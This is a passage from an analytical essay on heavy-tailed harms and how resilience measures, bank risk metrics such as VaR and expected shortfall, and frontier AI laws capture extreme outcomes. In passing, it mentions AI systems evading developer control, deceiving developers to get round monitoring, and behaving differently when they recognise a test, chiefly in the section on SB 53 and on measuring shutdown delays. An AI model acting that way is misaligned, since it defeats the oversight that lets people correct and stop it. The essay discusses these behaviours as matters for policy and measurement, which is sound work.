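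The mismatch probably arises because the losses do not follow a pure Pareto law. Elem and Talmon present a p-value below 0.001 as confirmation of the law, but in this kind of test a small p-value is evidence against it. The losses are still concentrated, but the exponent is doubtful. The sample also leaves out $61.8 billion of losses from ten collapses that no emergency pause could have stopped, such as those of the cryptocurrency Terra and the exchange FTX. Those ten events did more than six times the damage of the other 601, which hints at something like a dragon king, an outlier too large to fit the distribution of the other events.

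The heaviest tails are in deaths from disease. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied 72 major epidemics from the past 2,500 years and concluded that their death tolls are extremely heavy-tailed. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020), a reply by Álvaro Corral, fitted a Pareto law to the epidemics that killed more than about 33,000 people and found an exponent of 0.344. This must be the tail exponent α, because a density exponent below 1 is impossible for a tail of this kind. By comparison, *COVID-19* (2020) gives typical exponents of 2 to 4 for financial returns in developed economies, where extremes matter much less. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Taleb's book, concludes that "all the information resides in the tail", so the average of past pandemics is no basis for decisions about the next one. One reason the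 tail is so heavy is that outbreaks grow exponentially, so modest differences in growth rates become enormous differences in deaths.

Corral thought the claim that the average is infinite went beyond the data. A lognormal curve fitted the same epidemics about as well as the Pareto law. One sign of an infinite average is that the largest event's share of the total doesn't shrink as the record lengthens. Corral showed that lognormal samples can show the same pattern, because the share shrinks so slowly. His objection weakens the case for an infinite average but leaves the heavy tail in place.

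Wars appear to be similar. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020), by Taleb and colleagues, describes the pandemic exponent as "in line with destructive events like wars", which would put the exponent for wars below 1 as well. Cirillo and Taleb developed their method on war casualties before applying it to disease.

### The limit set by population

The average death toll must be finite, because no event can kill more people than are alive, about 8 billion. A Pareto curve has no upper limit, so Cirillo and Taleb used a mathematical transformation to remove the limit from the data, fitted the tail, and converted the result back. They found a risk that is "large yet finite".

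The cap has more effect when α is lower. If the curve starts at one death, capping it at 8 billion leaves the share of expected deaths from events that kill more than 100 people at 10 per cent when α is 1.5, but lowers it from 63 to 59 per cent when α is 1.1. The cap matters most when α is below 1, because the average would otherwise be infinite. If epidemics followed Corral's exponent of 0.344 from 33,000 deaths up to a cap of 8 billion, about three-quarters of all expected deaths would come from epidemics that kill more than a billion people. None of the 72 epidemics killed that many, so this estimate extends the curve well past the events used to fit it. The lognormal alternative would give a smaller figure, and the data are not enough to determine which is right.

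The cap also counts extinction as only 8 billion deaths. Some critics would include the people who could then never be born, which would give the tail far more weight.

### Models of AI harm

Researchers have offered models and examples of heavy-tailed AI harm, but they have not fitted a tail exponent to data. The mathematician and legal scholar Elija Perrier has proposed two ways AI harms could become heavy-tailed.

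*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) models an AI system with a control parameter, which might represent its computing power or degree of independence. The loss is zero while the parameter stays below a critical value. Once the parameter exceeds that value, the system jumps to a new state, and the loss depends on the size of the jump. If the parameter varies randomly around the critical value, a catastrophe occurs whenever it crosses that value from below.

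To obtain a Pareto tail, Perrier assumes that the jump grows without limit as the parameter gets closer to the threshold. If the jump is proportional to the distance from the threshold to the power −m, and the loss is proportional to the jump to the power p, then only a crossing within a distance proportional to y^(−1/(mp)) can cause a loss above y. If the parameter is also about equally likely to land anywhere near the threshold, the probability of such a loss is proportional to that distance, which gives a Pareto law with α = 1/(mp). With m = 1 and p = 2, α is 0.5, and with m = ½ and p = 1, it is 2. The heavy tail, and with it the answer to whether premise 1 is true, follows from these assumptions.

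Perrier's own worked example does not meet the assumption. He uses a standard form from catastrophe theory, the mathematics of sudden changes in systems, in which the distance between the old state and the new one is proportional to the square root of how far the parameter has passed the threshold. This jump is smallest near the threshold, and large losses occur only when the parameter goes far past it. Whether the losses have a heavy tail therefore depends on whether the parameter does. Perrier calls this a toy model and offers no data. It is a good reason to find out which quantities in real systems have thresholds, but it is not evidence that AI harms are heavy-tailed.

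The other route is a mixture of two distributions. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) models a warehouse picking robot this way. The robot nearly always behaves like ordinary automated machinery, whose performance engineers have measured, but with a small probability ε it has an extreme failure drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution. Because AI failure data are scarce, experts use judgement to set ε and the heaviness of the tail, then revise both as incidents accumulate.

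A heavy tail alone does not establish premise 1. For example, if 99 per cent of AI incidents caused an average harm of 3, and the other 1 per cent followed a Pareto law with α = 1.1 and an average of 11, the heavy-tailed incidents would contribute less than 4 per cent of the expected harm. If every harm on the heavy curve were a hundred times larger, their contribution would rise to 79 per cent, though α would still be 1.1. So even if α were known reliably, we would still need to estimate how often catastrophic incidents happen and how large they are.

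In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a plan for insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) see "signs of thickening tails" in a series of cases. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025 a solar company in Minnesota sued Google, saying that false statements in AI-generated search results had cost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Later cases include lawsuits over deaths and models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of deployments, so a defect in one model could harm thousands of customers at once. Trout and colleagues write that losses "could become heavy-tailed" if nobody controls these risks.

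These are examples, and nobody has fitted a curve to them. Their severity might also rise without any change in the underlying distribution, because the largest event in a sample from a Pareto law typically grows in proportion to the number of events raised to the power 1/α. Trout and colleagues estimate that an index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025. With α = 1.5, four times as many incidents would make the worst one about 2.5 times larger even if AI had become no more dangerous. The gap between a wrongly promised refund and a lawsuit for tens of millions is much larger than that. But those two cases come from a search for striking ones, and no court has yet accepted the claim for the later sum.

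The same report contains evidence pointing the other way. AI use grew faster than incidents did, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 per cent over the period. Trout and colleagues warn that the data are too noisy and cover too short a time for firm conclusions. Even a real fall in the rate would be weak evidence about the tail, because the rate mostly reflects small, frequent incidents.

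No AI catastrophe has happened, so there is no data on catastrophic losses to fit a distribution to. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that even the list of possible catastrophes is incomplete, so analysts cannot assign a probability to every one. They divide events into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. Relying only on the first group leads to what Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, assuming that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen. The paper's remedy borrows from a US government terrorism insurance programme, which has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a detailed hypothetical attack in which a car bomb scatters radioactive caesium over Atlanta. Teams would write similarly detailed AI scenarios, underwriters would estimate how likely and how costly each would be, and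 they would then repeat the process.

This moves harms out of the black-swan category, because someone has now imagined them, and Carpenter and colleagues think it could correct excessive pessimism as well as complacency. It cannot measure α. The simplest version of their model assumes that loss sizes follow an exponential distribution, which rules out a heavy tail.

### How far the premise holds

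The evidence for premise 1 is strongest for AI-assisted biological attacks, because researchers have measured the tail of pandemic deaths. If AI led to even a few additional pandemics, and these resembled natural ones in size, the extra deaths would have the same heavy tail. Both the Pareto and the lognormal curves put much of the expected harm in the few worst events. The resemblance is doubtful, though, because someone who designs a pathogen to kill might cause a worse pandemic than nature does, or might manage only a small attack, as Aum Shinrikyo did with sarin.

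Cyberattacks give weaker support. The estimated α is below 1, but a curve with a finite average fits about as well. The data also count victims and come from before AI agents could carry out attacks largely by themselves. Fraud figures point to a very large number of modest losses, though nobody has fitted a distribution to the AI-related ones. There are no recorded cases of loss of control, and the argument for placing it in the tail rests on claims about what a superintelligence could do, which cannot be tested statistically.

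When harms of several kinds add up, the heaviest-tailed kind accounts for most of the extreme outcomes. If AI makes pandemics even slightly more likely, the added risk could outweigh many moderate harms. Measured in deaths, premise 1 is more likely true than false, mainly because of the death tolls of past pandemics. Measured in money, there is too little evidence to favour either side.

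## Risk measures that miss the tail

Officials can usually tell whether a resilience programme has reduced moderate harms, because those harms happen often enough to count. It is much harder to tell whether the programme has reduced the risk of rare, extreme harms. Suppose British banks halved their fraud losses over five years while the chance of an engineered pandemic stayed the same. The yearly statistics would suggest clear success, but expected deaths from AI would hardly have changed. Bank regulators have had similar trouble, because a long run of ordinary trading days reveals little about the worst day. The two measures they have relied on respond very differently to extreme losses.

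### Value-at-risk and expected shortfall

In the 1990s banks began to summarise their exposure in a figure called value-at-risk (VaR). The 99 per cent VaR of an uncertain loss L is the smallest amount x for which the chance of losing more than x is at most 1 per cent:

VaR = the smallest x such that P(L above x) ≤ 0.01.

Expected shortfall (ES) at 99 per cent is the average loss in the worst 1 per cent of cases.

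Imagine a society with a 5 per cent chance each year of a loss of 10 and a 0.4 per cent chance of a loss of 1,000, and assume that the two never fall in the same year. The chance of losing more than zero is 5.4 per cent, which is too high for zero to be the VaR. The chance of losing more than 10 is only 0.4 per cent, so the VaR is 10. For ES, the worst 1 per cent of cases consists of the 0.4 per cent in which the society loses 1,000 and another 0.6 per cent in which it loses 10. The average is

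(0.4 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 10) / 1 = 406.

ES averages losses over exactly the worst 1 per cent of the probability, even when that means counting only some of the cases in which the society loses 10. Averaging all losses of 10 or more would instead give about 83, and averaging only losses above 10 would give 1,000.

If a resilience programme halves the common loss, VaR falls from 10 to 5, while ES falls only from 406 to 403. The table compares this with two other changes.

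| Change | 99% VaR | 99% ES | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 406 | 4.5 |
| The common loss is half as large | 5 | 403 | 4.25 |
| The extreme loss is half as likely | 10 | 208 | 2.5 |
| The extreme loss is ten times as large | 10 | 4,006 | 40.5 |

Judged by VaR, only the programme that leaves the extreme loss unchanged is worthwhile. The society could also become far more dangerous without its VaR changing.

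Officials would be slow to discover the mistake from experience. With a yearly probability of 0.4 per cent, there is a 92 per cent chance that the extreme loss doesn't occur in twenty years. If its probability had doubled at the start of the programme, the chance of twenty years without it would still be 85 per cent. An official in charge for those twenty years would probably have a good record either way.

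### Pooled risks and the change in bank rules

The VaR of combined risks can also exceed the sum of their separate VaRs. Suppose a health ministry manages one risk and a cybersecurity agency manages another, independent one, and each has a 0.6 per cent yearly chance of losing 100. Each body correctly reports a VaR of zero, because its chance of any loss is below 1 per cent. But the chance of at least one loss is 1 − 0.994², or about 1.2 per cent, so the country as a whole has a VaR of 100. ES doesn't have this defect. It is 60 for each body and about 100.4 for the two together, which is less than the sum of 120.

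Philippe Artzner, Freddy Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, set out four conditions that a sensible measure should satisfy:

- If one set of holdings loses at least as much as another in every possible outcome, its risk is at least as high.
- Adding a certain amount of cash lowers the risk by that amount.
- Doubling every holding doubles the risk.
- The risk of two holdings together is no greater than the sum of their separate risks.

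VaR satisfies the first three and fails the last, as the example of the ministry and the agency shows. Carlo Acerbi and Dirk Tasche (2002) proved in *On the Coherence of Expected Shortfall* that ES satisfies all four. However, the last condition applies only when the total loss is the sum of the separate losses. A cyberattack that closed hospitals during a pandemic would make both disasters worse, and the country could face more risk than the sum of the two agencies' figures even if both used ES.

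Since 1996, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes capital rules for international banks, had let banks use a 99 per cent VaR to calculate how much capital they must hold against trading losses. After the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, it concluded that VaR did not capture tail risk, since a bank could take on a small chance of an enormous loss without needing more capital. In 2012 it proposed replacing VaR with ES, and it adopted a 97.5 per cent ES in *Minimum Capital Requirements for Market Risk* (2016).

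The lower level of 97.5 per cent was meant to keep the two measures comparable. The committee also expected it to give steadier results, less sensitive to single outliers, than a more extreme level would. If losses follow a bell curve, the measures are almost equal, with the 97.5 per cent ES 2.34 standard deviations above the average and the 99 per cent VaR 2.33 above it. For a heavy-tailed Pareto law, the ES is about 63 per cent higher than the VaR when the tail exponent α is 1.5, and nearly five times as high when α is 1.1.

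The rules use ES to set how much capital a bank needs, but they still use VaR to test its model against actual results. Over 250 trading days, losses should exceed a correct 99 per cent VaR on two or three days, which is easy to check by counting. ES has no equally simple check, because no single day's loss can show that an average of rare losses is wrong.

### Where expected shortfall fails

Few organisations have seen enough extreme events to estimate ES well. In the society that loses 10 or 1,000, the true ES is 406. A statistician with a hundred years of records would treat the single worst year as the worst 1 per cent, so the estimate would never be close to 406. About two times in three, the century would contain no extreme loss and the estimate would be 10. Otherwise it would be 1,000.

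When the tail is so heavy that α is 1 or less, ES is infinite for the same reason that the expected loss is. Henderson and colleagues' exponent for cyber events, 0.74, is in that range. VaR remains finite, which can be falsely reassuring. For a Pareto distribution with a minimum loss of 1, reducing α from 1.1 to 0.9 raises the 99 per cent VaR from about 66 to about 167, while ES goes from about 720 to infinity.

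For deaths, the size of the population makes ES finite again, but ES then depends heavily on that limit. Without a cap, Corral's curve for epidemics that kill more than about 33,000 people would give 1.4 per cent of them a death toll larger than the number of people alive. A 99 per cent ES for such an epidemic would therefore largely reflect how the analyst imposed the cap.

ES also covers only losses that someone has put into the model. If the analysts in the imaginary society had never thought of the extreme loss, they would have calculated an ES of 10, the same as the VaR, and might have been reassured by the match. Any model built from recorded incidents omits loss of control in the same way. Carpenter and colleagues' invented scenarios could include it, but underwriters would then have to judge its probability, and ES would be only as good as their judgement.

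Finally, ES is an average, so very different tails can have nearly the same ES. If the extreme loss were 10,000 instead of 1,000 and ten times less likely, the society's ES would rise only from 406 to 409.6. Anyone who believes that a loss of 10,000 would be irreversible but a loss of 1,000 would not needs another way to record the difference.

### Severity lines in law

American state laws on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, use something cruder than either measure, a single line. California's SB 53 defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive's unofficial copy of the law, the model must also have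 done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Under the law, an incident with 51 deaths and the extinction of humanity both qualify, although extinction would kill about 157 million times as many people. An incident with 51 serious injuries and no deaths would also qualify. AI-assisted fraud would not qualify even if the FBI's $893 million total exceeded $1 billion, because the law counts damage from a single incident and the losses came from thousands of separate thefts.

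Legislators have lowered the casualty threshold in frontier AI laws, moving it towards the middle of the distribution. A California State Assembly committee's analysis of an earlier draft of the state's bill gave the threshold as more than 100 deaths. New York's original law used 100 deaths or serious injuries, and a 2026 amendment replaced that with more than 50, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois has since adopted a definition that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as "virtually identical" to the other two. The lower threshold covers more events but does not distinguish among those far above it.

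Two states could record the same number of incidents with losses above $1 billion and face very different risks, because the average size of those losses depends on the tail of the distribution. If the losses follow a Pareto distribution with α = 3, they average $1.5 billion. With α = 1.1 they average $11 billion, and with α = 1 or less the average is infinite.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, used a finer scale with several classes of severity. It classed events as "substantial" if they caused 1 to 99 casualties, "severe" if they caused up to a million deaths, and "catastrophic" above a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. An accident with 51 deaths, which would meet the Californian threshold, would be only "substantial". The experts gave considerable probability to both the middle classes and the catastrophic one, which a single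 threshold would have hidden. But the catastrophic class still includes both a million deaths and eight billion. According to the survey's notes, some examples in the same class may differ in severity, since authoritarian lock-in, a dictatorship that nobody can remove, might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

The Californian law also covers incidents well below its headline threshold. Developers must report "critical safety incidents", which include a loss of control that injures one person. They also include cases where a model deceives its developer to get round monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Reports of such deception are almost the only information the scheme provides about loss of control before it does damage. The law also lets developers set several tiers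 of threshold in their own safety plans, but doesn't require them to.

A threshold of 50 deaths is therefore reasonable as a trigger for reporting, since officials don't need a finer scale to know that 51 deaths call for an investigation. It becomes misleading if people count the incidents above it and treat the total as a measure of catastrophic risk.

Researchers have begun to use the same threshold. In 2026 Harvard's Belfer Center published a "pre-mortem", an exercise in which people imagine that a disaster has happened and work back to its causes. Co-author Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, explained in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that the team defined a major AI-enabled terrorist event as one with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, because frontier AI laws use similar figures. He expects such an event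 to come from a poorly safeguarded closed model or an open-weight one.

Casper described the aim of AI risk management as lowering the rate of very bad incidents and making them "more endurable" when they happen. The team also hoped its work would help people prevent a second or third event if a first one occurred. These are sensible goals for an attack that kills a few hundred people, but the overall rate could fall while the deadliest events stayed just as frequent. If the death tolls of major events followed a Pareto law with α = 1.1, only about one in 158 would kill more than 5,000 people. Stopping half of the rest would almost halve the yearly number of major events without preventing any of the deadliest.

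### Indicators of resilience

Governments could instead measure the defences themselves. Milan Gandhi, Peter Cihon and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, which sorts a country's indicators into three groups. Vulnerability covers background conditions such as population health. Coping capacity covers what a country can use straight after a shock, such as emergency services and stockpiles. Adaptive capacity covers policies that work over years, such as training more cybersecurity staff.

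The prototype covers two threats, cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks. Gandhi and colleagues considered a category for loss of control but left it out because the definitions needed to assess it "remain underdeveloped". Someone could therefore complete every entry for a country without learning anything about loss of control.

They tried the framework on Australia. The country scored full marks on one index for real-time disease surveillance, but it had 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people against an average of 4.6 among rich countries. Only 15 per cent of government bodies met the required cybersecurity practices in 2024, and sellers of synthetic DNA had no duty to screen orders. These findings are useful and identify problems a minister could fix. But the team could not say whether Australia was resilient enough, because they had no target level and no comparable results for other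 countries. They did not attempt an overall score.

Suppose a new open-weight model doubles the chance of a pandemic that kills a billion people. The indicators for hospital beds, infant mortality and vaccine stocks would not change. An indicator for the availability of weapons materials, expertise and equipment might rise, if the assessor counted an AI system as expertise. A country that introduced DNA screening and disease surveillance would improve its score and might also make such a pandemic less likely. A few of the biological indicators therefore track causes of extreme outcomes, but none measures how large an outbreak the country could contain.

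Covid was a rough test of this sort of measurement. Many of the Australian figures came from the 2021 edition of the Global Health Security Index. The 2019 edition, the last before the pandemic, ranked the United States first for preparedness and Britain second, but both had more Covid deaths per head than most other rich countries. Australia, ranked fourth, did far better. One pandemic can't discredit an index, but the countries that scored highest for capacity did not reliably use it.

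The framework could even raise the risk it omits. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that AI companies might use its results to adjust safeguards, so that a model with some ability to attack computers would be a lower priority in a country with strong cyber defences. If the results reflected only how well the country handles routine attacks, a company might relax its safeguards based on evidence that is irrelevant to the worst ones.

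Later work covers a wider range of threats. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) applies the framework to companies that deploy AI agents. Its 16 indicators include how much an agent may do without approval, whether someone can halt it quickly, and whether the company has committed in advance to limits on capability. Several of the indicators are relevant to loss of control, at least in its early stages. The team tried them on 21 public documents from Microsoft, searching for 306 keywords and keeping 142 relevant passages.

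Simons and colleagues found 25 matches for risk thresholds, more than for any other indicator they singled out. But when they read the passages, firm red lines were among the weaker areas, along with emergency shutdown duties, redress for people harmed and public incident reporting. Coverage was strongest where it suited Microsoft's products, such as security software. A score based on how often a topic came up would have rewarded the company for discussing limits it had not firmly accepted. They also stress that public documents cannot be used to establish what a company does in practice.

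They don't test whether companies with better coverage have fewer or less severe incidents, and leave that to future work. That study would be worth doing, but nearly all the incidents in it would be small. A strong correlation would confirm that the indicators work against moderate harms, but their effect on catastrophic harms would still be unknown.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) covers more of the extreme cases, with scenarios for loss of control and concentration of power alongside biological and cyber threats. Its loss-of-control scenarios vary by whether few or many actors have the dangerous capability, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has already begun to improve itself. The scenarios differ in six features, but the size of the harm is not one of them. A planner could prepare for every type of crisis it covers and still not know whether the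 plans would work for a crisis a hundred times larger.

### The case for measurable indicators

Defenders of these indicators can reply that nobody can manage the probability of extinction directly. Ministers can't set a target for it that auditors could check, and estimates of it vary so widely that a government could claim almost any policy had reduced it. But a department can buy vaccines and count them, or require DNA screening and send test orders to see whether sellers refuse them. Gandhi and colleagues also argue that a country has to assess its defences before a shock, often without data from earlier ones, and that a structured assessment is better than none.

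The reply is a strong reason to collect indicators. Bank regulators reached a similar compromise when they kept VaR for testing models, although they no longer trusted it to set capital. The reply is a weaker reason to judge the whole strategy by those indicators, because the easiest things to count come from the part of the distribution where resilience already works. An agency that had to show progress every year would have good reason to spend its money there.

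Some measurable quantities are directly connected to extreme outcomes. If infections with a new virus double every three days, a surveillance system that detects the virus twelve days earlier will find it when there are one-sixteenth as many cases. Officials can measure the detection delay in exercises with simulated samples. They could also time how long a data-centre operator takes to disconnect a misbehaving system, first with warning and then without. Neither measurement gives the probability of a catastrophe, and an AI able to recognise an exercise might behave differently during one. But both delays could grow even as fraud losses fell, hospital beds increased and fewer incidents occurred each year.

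## What a protective measure does to extreme outcomes

A health service that detects new diseases sooner is better prepared for a large outbreak as well as a small one. A refund scheme helps after a small theft but not after a crisis that bankrupts the banks. Premise 2, that resilience loses its effect as severity grows, treats such measures alike. A measure can change a harm distribution in at least four ways:

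- It makes harmful events rarer, whatever their size.
- It cuts every loss by the same proportion.
- It works up to some severity and then stops working.
- It reduces small losses but makes the largest ones worse.

Premise 2 is true of measures that stop working or backfire, and false of the others.

### Four changes to one Pareto law

The table gives one example of each kind of change to a Pareto distribution of losses with a tail exponent α of 1.5 and a minimum loss of 1.

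| Change | Chance of a loss above 100 | Chance of a loss above 10,000 | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 |
| Half of all events never happen | 0.05% | 1 in 2,000,000 | 1.5 |
| Every loss halves | 0.035% | 1 in 2,830,000 | 1.5 |
| Losses below 100 disappear | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.3 |
| Losses below 100 disappear and larger ones double | 0.1% | 1 in 354,000 | 0.6 |

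If a measure halves every loss, an event can cause a loss above 100 only if it would otherwise have caused one above 200. The probability of that is 200^(−1.5), or 0.035 per cent, which is about 65 per cent lower than the 0.1 per cent chance without the measure. The chance of exceeding any higher level, such as 10,000 or a million, falls by the same proportion.

Removing every loss below 100 eliminates 90 per cent of the expected harm, far more than halving every loss does, but it does not change the chance of a larger loss. Critics picture resilience this way. Whether such a measure is worthwhile depends on whether a society could recover from a loss of 10,000. In the last row, expected harm is 80 per cent lower than with no protection, but a loss above 10,000 is nearly three times as likely.

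Real measures rarely stop so abruptly. Suppose a fund absorbs the first 100 of every loss. The chance that more than 100 remains is then 0.035 per cent, the same as if every loss were halved. But the fund lowers the chance that more than 10,000 remains by only 1.5 per cent. Evaluating only losses around 100 would not distinguish the fund from a measure that halves every loss.

The comparison also depends on the tail exponent α. Halving every loss multiplies the chance of exceeding any high level by 2^(−α), so the benefit is smaller when α is lower and the tail is heavier. With Corral's exponent for epidemics, 0.344, the chance falls by only 21 per cent, whereas halving the number of epidemics would halve it. Preventing outbreaks could therefore do more against the deadliest diseases than making each outbreak half as deadly. The formula fails for death tolls near the world's population, because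 halving every death toll would make extinction impossible. No real measure is likely to keep its full effect in events that extreme.

### Where real measures fall

Nobody can run a trial on catastrophes, so the best way to sort real measures is to ask how each one works.

Patching, the repair of known software flaws, makes successful attacks rarer. An attack through a repaired flaw fails whether the intruder wanted one company's payroll or control of a power grid. But patching cannot stop attacks through flaws that the software's maker does not know about, and the attackers who know of such flaws are probably the most capable. Patching may therefore stop a larger share of minor attacks than of major ones.

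Backups are closer to a proportional cut in harm. An organisation that restores its systems from an offline copy might lose a few days' work instead of everything, and thousands of organisations could do the same after a single attack. The benefit would shrink if they all needed the same few specialists in the same week. Backups also can't undo a data theft or repair a damaged turbine. Bernardi and colleagues list spare capacity and rapid repair plans among their remedies for attacks on infrastructure, but these would also fall short if too much broke at once.

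Air filtration removes airborne particles regardless of how deadly they are, so it is no less effective against more lethal diseases, but it can be less effective against more contagious ones. If each patient infects 1.5 others on average, a 40 per cent cut in transmission lowers that number to 0.9 and the outbreak dies out. If each patient infects six, the same cut lowers it only to 3.6, and most people may still catch the disease.

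Stockpiled vaccines work against the diseases they target but may not work at all against a pathogen that someone has altered to evade them. An attacker who wanted to kill as many people as possible would have good reason to alter a pathogen this way. A vaccine developed during the outbreak would avoid this problem but would arrive too late for the first victims.

Media literacy probably stops working at a lower severity. Bernardi and colleagues list public awareness campaigns among the defences against AI-made election propaganda. Teaching people to check sources may reduce the number misled by a fake. In a pandemic, media literacy might at most help people recognise sound health advice.

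Compensation has the clearest limits. It moves a loss from the victim to someone else, so it works only while that person can pay, and it cannot reverse deaths.

A protective measure can cover most incidents but only a small share of the losses. Elem and Talmon documented thefts and collapses in decentralised finance, and an emergency pause could have limited 601 of them. Those 601 exploits were 85 per cent of the incidents but accounted for only about 12 per cent of the money lost. The kinds of event that a pause would not have covered happened to include the largest losses, such as Terra's collapse.

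Among the 601 cases, the protection did not obviously weaken as losses grew. Operators used emergency powers in 130 of them, about a fifth, but these involved $7.5 billion of the $9.6 billion lost. However, the powers did not always contain the damage. In a set of 52 cases with verified details, the small groups of keyholders who made most of the interventions had a containment success rate of only 38 per cent.

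### Levees

Flood defences are the standard example of protection that makes extremes worse. A levee, an embankment along a river, stops ordinary floods. People then build on the land behind it, so a flood that gets over the levee does more damage. Researchers have discussed this levee effect since the geographer Gilbert White's work in 1945.

Levees in the Netherlands can withstand floods that occur only once in 500 to 10,000 years. According to a review of the evidence by Di Baldassarre, Kreibich and colleagues (2018), *An interdisciplinary research agenda to explore the unintended consequences*, the urban area that a flood could reach grew sixfold during the twentieth century. The share of urban land in flood-prone places fell after a catastrophic flood in 1953, then rose from about 27 to 31 per cent as the country strengthened its defences.

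Towns grew for many reasons, so these figures do not show that the levees caused the building. To address this, Georgic and Klaiber (2022), in *A Flood of Construction*, compared changes in housebuilding between areas that gained a levee and areas that did not. New levees raised the rate of residential development by more than 50 per cent. The effect weakened over time but lasted for decades.

A levee can reduce expected flood damage even if people build more behind it, while making the worst flood more damaging. Suppose a town has a 2 per cent yearly chance of a flood that does 100 units of damage, an expected loss of 2 a year. A levee cuts the chance to 0.2 per cent. Even if the value of the property behind it then grows sixfold, the expected loss is only 1.2. The levee would raise expected damage only if that value grew more than tenfold. But the worst flood now does 600 units of damage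 instead of 100. This fits a UC Davis study of one levee district on the Mississippi. The levees there prevented an estimated $51 million of flood damage a year, but when levees fail, the long-term damage can be far worse than if nobody had built them.

Growth on protected land can also be deliberate. Di Baldassarre and colleagues point out that governments often build defences so that people can use valuable land near ports and jobs, and may include the expected growth in their risk calculations. Problems arise when building exceeds the plan, and the extra development can then justify still higher levees. In a model by the economists Ouazad and Kahn, policymakers who cannot commit to long-term plans tend to build too many levees.

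The evidence on complacency is less consistent. Informed residents of four communities in north-eastern Italy rated their agreement with several statements from 1 to 5. On average, they gave 4.49 to the statement that flood defences make villagers feel safe, and 3.92 to the statement that the defences eliminate the possibility of serious damage. But households in protected parts of Germany and France sometimes took more precautions than those in unprotected areas. The protected German households were also more likely to have flood insurance, because of how Germany's insurance system works.

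Di Baldassarre and colleagues conclude that it is still unclear which conditions trigger the levee effect, partly because many studies measure only building, not the resulting risk. *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, for example, defines the levee effect as urban growth but acknowledges that it would be better to include the resulting risk. There is therefore fairly strong evidence that levees attract building, but much weaker evidence that they raise total risk.

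### Fire suppression

Putting out wildfires might also make the worst ones worse, because brush and dead wood that would have burned in a small fire remain to feed a larger one. Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024), in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*, distinguish this build-up, known as the suppression paradox, from what they call the suppression bias. The bias arises because firefighters can put out mild fires but not the most intense ones, so the fires that keep burning are mostly intense even if no extra fuel has accumulated.

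To isolate the bias, Kreider and colleagues simulated thousands of fires under identical conditions and varied only the firefighting. The largest 1 per cent of fires accounted for 91 per cent of the area burned under maximum suppression, compared with 4 per cent under no suppression. Their share was larger because suppression had eliminated the small fires. Suppression never makes a fire larger in the model, which calculates a suppressed fire's spread as a fraction of its unsuppressed spread, and the total area burned falls.

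The same happens in the Pareto example. Once all losses below 100 disappear, larger losses account for all of the harm instead of 10 per cent of it, although none of them has grown. The suppression bias therefore belongs with the effects of measures that stop working at some severity. Because of this bias, suppression helps less as conditions get worse. As the simulated climate became drier, the burned area doubled every 14 years under maximum suppression and every 39 years with none.

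Only the fuel build-up could make the largest fires larger, and Kreider and colleagues left it out of their model. Another simulation, in *Using Unplanned Fires to Help Suppressing Future Large Fires in Mediterranean Forests*, includes it. In that model, strong suppression in mild weather increased the area that large fires burned in extreme conditions.

Historical evidence on whether fire suppression makes extreme fires worse is mixed. Keeley, Fotheringham and Morais (1999), in *Reexamining Fire Suppression Impacts on Brushland Fire Regimes*, accept that suppression let hazardous fuel accumulate in conifer forests across much of the western United States, but they found no such effect in California's shrublands. The number of fires there had risen since 1910, but average fire size had not increased in any county. The largest tenth of fires accounted for 75 per cent of the burned area up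 to 1950 and 79 per cent afterwards, and Los Angeles County had a fire of 24,000 hectares as early as 1878.

In the Santa Monica Mountains, brush only 11 to 20 years old made up 38 per cent of what large fires burned, so those fires didn't depend on decades of stored fuel. Keeley and colleagues attribute most of the burned area to hot, dry winds, which can exceed 100 kilometres an hour and spread fire through brush of any age.

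Even forests don't all follow the pattern. *Is Wildfire Suppression in Giant Sequoia Groves a Problem, a Solution, or Neither?* reports no relationship between the years since a grove last burned and the share of it that burned severely. In Catalonia, modeling by Brotons, Aquilué and colleagues (2013) in *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes* showed that firefighting could offset the effects of a worsening climate, but only if it was strong and active. *Novel wildfire regimes under climate change and human activity* attributes the disagreement partly to how rarely researchers have monitored the effects of suppression over the long term. Stored fuel is a danger in some forests, but the evidence does not support a general rule that suppression causes giant fires.

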